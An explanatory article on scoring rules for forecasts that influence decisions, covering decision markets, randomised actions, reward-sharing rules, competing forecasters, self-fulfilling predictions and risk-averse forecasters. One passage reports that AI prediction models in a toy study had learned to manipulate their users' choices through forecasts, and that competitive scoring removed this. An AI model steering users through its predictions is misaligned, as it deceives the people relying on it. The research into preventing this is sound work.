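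An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is low when either success or failure is nearly certain. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for steering the doctor to the more predictable treatment. Surgery would have to cure more than 90 percent of patients before the forecaster preferred it to a drug that nearly always fails. The logarithmic score creates the same incentive, with expected penalties of 0.67 for surgery and 0.33 for the drug. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that every scoring rule that treats the possible outcomes symmetrically has this problem if the user always takes the action that looks best.

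Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser cancels all trades on the actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is 1/3. If the trader reports this, the company invests in wind, the solar trades are void and the trader earns nothing. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

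### Giving every action a chance

One solution is for the doctor to give some patients the treatment that looks worse. Suppose 90 percent of patients receive the treatment with the higher forecast, and a randomly chosen 10 percent receive the other. The evaluator divides each Brier penalty by the probability that the patient would get the treatment they received. The evaluator then scores the forecast for the less promising treatment on only a tenth of patients, but multiplies each of those penalties by ten.

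On average, the forecaster's penalty is the same as if every patient had received both treatments and the evaluator had scored both forecasts. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Forecasting 0.05 for surgery raises the expected penalty to 0.63, because some patients now have surgery whatever the forecaster says.

Chen and colleagues prove that this method works with any strictly proper scoring rule, provided that every action has a positive probability. They also prove that no market can strictly reward honesty about every action without such randomisation. There are a few exceptions for a single forecaster, but they are too rare to be useful. The forecaster doesn't have to know the probabilities in advance, only that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the evaluator will divide by the correct probability.

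This method works even when only the doctor knows the doctor's goals, because the evaluator needs only the outcome and the probability with which the action was chosen. But it lowers the number of patients who recover from 60 in 100 to 55. Giving the drug to only 1 percent of patients would nearly eliminate this loss, but the honest forecaster would then receive a penalty of 0.81/0.01 = 81 for each patient the drug cured. Chen and colleagues also doubt that users would keep a promise to take an action they already know is bad.

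### Giving the forecaster a stake in the result

A doctor who refuses to randomise can have the forecaster share in the results. Suppose the evaluator adds 1 to the Brier penalty for every patient who isn't cured. If a treatment cures with probability p, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is now

p(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 1 − p²,

which falls as p rises. It is 0.64 for surgery and 0.99 for the drug, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the doctor to the drug. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result doesn't apply, because this rule treats cures and failures differently.

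Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* characterizes all the rules that make honesty optimal for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, assuming the user always follows the recommendation. It proves that the expert's reward must be a linear function of the utility the user obtains, and must never fall as that utility rises. Apart from the recommendation, the rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected utility of the recommended action. A rule that also rewarded accurate predictions of, say, the variance of the result would give the expert a reason to recommend actions with predictable results.

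These rules amount to selling the forecaster shares in the user's project, at a price that rises with the number bought. In the example, a whole share pays 1 if the patient recovers, and the price rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecaster buys more of it. A forecaster who recommends surgery buys 0.6 of a share, because beyond that point the price exceeds the chance of recovery. This costs 0.18 and pays 0.36 on average, for an expected profit of 0.18. A forecaster who recommends the drug buys only 0.1 of a share and expects a profit of 0.005. The purchase reveals the forecaster's belief, and the profit is always half of (1 − the penalty in the rule above), so the two schemes give the same incentives.

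When the patient cares only about being cured, the expected utility is the probability of a cure, so the evaluator learns everything that matters to the patient. Other patients also care about side effects. Suppose a stronger drug cures 90 percent of patients but has side effects 0.35 times as bad as not being cured. A patient's expected loss is 0.45 with this drug and 0.40 with surgery. Adding the full Brier penalty brings the forecaster's totals to 0.54 and 0.64, so the forecaster again prefers the wrong treatment, in this case the drug.

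Boeken and colleagues prove that a small enough accuracy penalty avoids this problem. If penalties lie between 0 and 1, and the expected utilities of any two actions always differ by more than Δ, the evaluator can multiply the penalty by Δ and add it to the user's loss. With Δ = 0.04, the totals are 0.41 for surgery and 0.454 for the stronger drug. The evaluator has to know a Δ smaller than any difference in expected utility between this user's actions.

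The forecaster's reward depends on how much the user valued the result, so the evaluator has to learn this, but only afterwards, when the user can report it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that this can fail if the outcome changes what users want or whether they can report it honestly. A user who pays the forecaster also has a reason to understate how well things went.

If the forecaster's reward is a weighted sum of users' utilities, honest reporting maximizes its expected value even when users have different goals. Honest forecasts let each user choose the action that is best for them, so the result holds for any positive weights. The same argument shows that every mixture of users' losses is a proper scoring rule. But an evaluator who never learns how users valued their results can't calculate the reward.

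Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their results to several experts. If each expert's information could overturn any recommendation, no expert may hold a position that profits when the project fails. Unlike a prediction market, a rule that strictly rewards honesty must also pay experts whose information turns out to be worthless to the user.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution needs neither randomisation nor knowledge of the user's utility. Two forecasters each give a probability for every treatment, and each one's penalty is their own Brier penalty minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the doctor to a more predictable treatment, because doing so lowers both Brier penalties equally.

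Suppose both forecasters say 0.05 for surgery and 0.1 for the drug, although their honest forecast for surgery is 0.6. The doctor chooses the drug, and the forecasters tie. Either could do better by saying 0.6 for surgery. If the doctor judges each treatment by its more favourable forecast, the patient then has surgery, and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.55² ≈ 0.30 on average. Overstating the drug doesn't help either, because the doctor then prescribes the drug and the exaggerated forecast is scored against the outcome.

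Hudson studies a user who has two or more forecasters and relies on the most favourable forecast for each action. Hudson proves that the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning any set of reports that no forecaster can improve on alone, and that all the forecasts for that action are honest. The user only has to decide which forecast looks best, and never has to explain why. With exactly two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works for users who maximise expected utility. Hudson is interested in AI systems that only make predictions. In a toy environment, models trained on this competitive score predicted more accurately and left the user better off, and the training removed manipulation they had already learned.

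The theorems assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the problem returns when one of them is mistaken. Suppose one forecaster sincerely believes that the drug cures 70 percent of patients. A doctor who relies on the most favourable forecast then prescribes the drug, even if the better-informed forecaster honestly reports that surgery cures 60 percent and the drug 10 percent.

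A doctor averages two forecasts for each treatment and chooses the treatment with the higher average. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 0.6 for surgery and 0.4 for the drug, so the doctor chooses surgery and the forecasters tie. If that forecaster instead says 0.1 for both treatments, the average for surgery falls to 0.35 and the doctor prescribes the drug. The forecaster then beats the rival, whose forecast for the drug is off by 0.6, by 0.6² = 0.36. The better-informed forecaster therefore gains by steering the doctor to the treatment the rival forecasts least accurately.

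### Forecasts that bring about their own outcomes

The forecasts for surgery and the drug changed the doctor's choice but not the chance that each treatment works. Some forecasts change the probability of the event itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money when the forecast worries them, so the chance of a run becomes

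f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is honest here if it equals the chance of a run that results from publishing it. Only the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are honest, and their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The score therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.1, which leaves the bank fairly safe, to 0.9, which probably ruins it. It also rewards exaggeration, since a forecaster who announces that a run is certain raises its chance to 0.946 and has an expected penalty of 0.054, the lowest possible.

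Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are events with only one honest forecast, and a dishonest forecast scores better. If the influence function is drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except perhaps when it is exactly 0 or 1. Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructs a class of rules that prevents it in a model with audits.

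The error is small if the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome. Let s be the most the true probability can change per unit change in the forecast. Under a rule with curve ℓ, the best report differs from the probability it produces by at most s times the ratio of the curve's slope to its second derivative. For the Brier score this ratio is at most 1/2, so with s = 0.1 the best report is wrong by at most 0.05.

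For yes-or-no events, the evaluator can make the ratio as small as they like. The curve −e^(−kp), for example, has a ratio of 1/k everywhere. With k = 10, the best forecast for the bank is about 0.063, which produces a 0.088 chance of a run, so the forecaster no longer gains by causing one. But this curve requires an extreme choice of users, with about 22,000 times less weight on thresholds near 1 than near 0. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes.

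### Asking for a forecast for each action

Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because announcing any forecast makes it wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that introduces social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. In their example, the outbreak happens if and only if there is no distancing. Any forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast lets it happen.

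The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, a chance of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Both are correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that correct conditional forecasts are guaranteed to exist only if publishing the forecast affects the outcome solely through the conditions it names. If a frightening forecast also led people to stay at home without a government order, forecasts conditional on government policy alone might not have a correct answer.

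Conditional forecasts have the same problem as the two treatments, because the evaluator sees the outcome under only one of the conditions. In another of Boeken and colleagues' examples, a forecaster predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, so that drivers take a road where traffic is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule whose expected score depends on the difficulty of the event can reward correct forecasts for every way that forecasts might influence actions. This is true even if every action has some chance of being taken, unless the evaluator also divides the score by the probability of the action taken.

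Their remedy is to subtract the part of the penalty that comes from the event's unpredictability. Suppose n patients receive a treatment with forecast p, and a fraction p̂ of them recover. The evaluator sets the penalty at

(p − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

If seven of ten surgery patients recover after a forecast of 0.6, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. The second term cancels the average effect of luck, so the expected penalty is exactly (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true chance of a cure. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of zero whether the doctor chooses surgery or the drug, so steering the doctor no longer improves the expected score.

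The evaluator needs at least two results for each treatment in use but no information about the doctor's goals, and the doctor can always choose the treatment that looks best. The guarantee covers only forecasts for treatments that patients receive. A forecaster who says 0.05 for surgery and 0.1 for the drug also expects a penalty of zero, so the rule neither rewards nor punishes steering, and even a slight preference between the treatments can decide what the forecaster reports. If the forecaster is sure about the drug but thinks surgery's cure rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, an honest surgery forecast has an expected penalty of 0.01, and the rule again rewards steering the doctor to the drug. Honesty is strictly best for every treatment only if the doctor gives each one some chance of being chosen.

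### Forecasters with aims of their own

A forecaster can also have reasons to misreport that are unrelated to the user's choice. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that under the quadratic rule, forecasters who dislike risk move their reports towards 0.5, while those who like risk move them away from 0.5. For example, suppose the payment is proportional to 1 minus the Brier penalty, and the forecaster's utility is proportional to the square root of the payment. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.75 will then report about 0.69.

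Evaluators who don't know how cautious a forecaster is can't correct the payments for it, but they can use the score as the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed this in 2013. Someone who believes 0.75 has a 0.8125 chance of winning after an honest report and a lower chance after any other. Since the prize is either won or lost, cautious and reckless forecasters both prefer a higher chance of winning.

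Some people distort probabilities, for example by acting as if a 1 percent chance were 5 percent. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that they report the distorted numbers under a proper scoring rule, and that an evaluator who knows the pattern of distortion can recover their true beliefs. Others have a stake in the decision, like a surgeon who earns more when patients choose surgery. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) covers such experts. The remedy is to compensate them for decisions they like less, which requires knowing what they stand to lose.

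Contests that reward only the top forecaster encourage exaggeration, even from people who don't mind risk. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 0.6 chance of happening, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 0.6, they tie and each has a one in ten chance of the prize. If one of them reports 0.61 instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 60 percent of the time.

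In 2018, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the organiser holds a lottery for one point on each event. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning the point is 1/n, plus 1/n times the amount by which their Brier penalty is below the average of the others'. The contestant with the most points at the end wins the prize. Among the ten forecasters, an honest report gives a chance of 0.1, and a report of 1 lowers it to 0.084. If the events are independent, honesty maximises the chance of winning each point and so of winning the contest. The lotteries add luck, so the best forecaster is likely to win only if there are many events.
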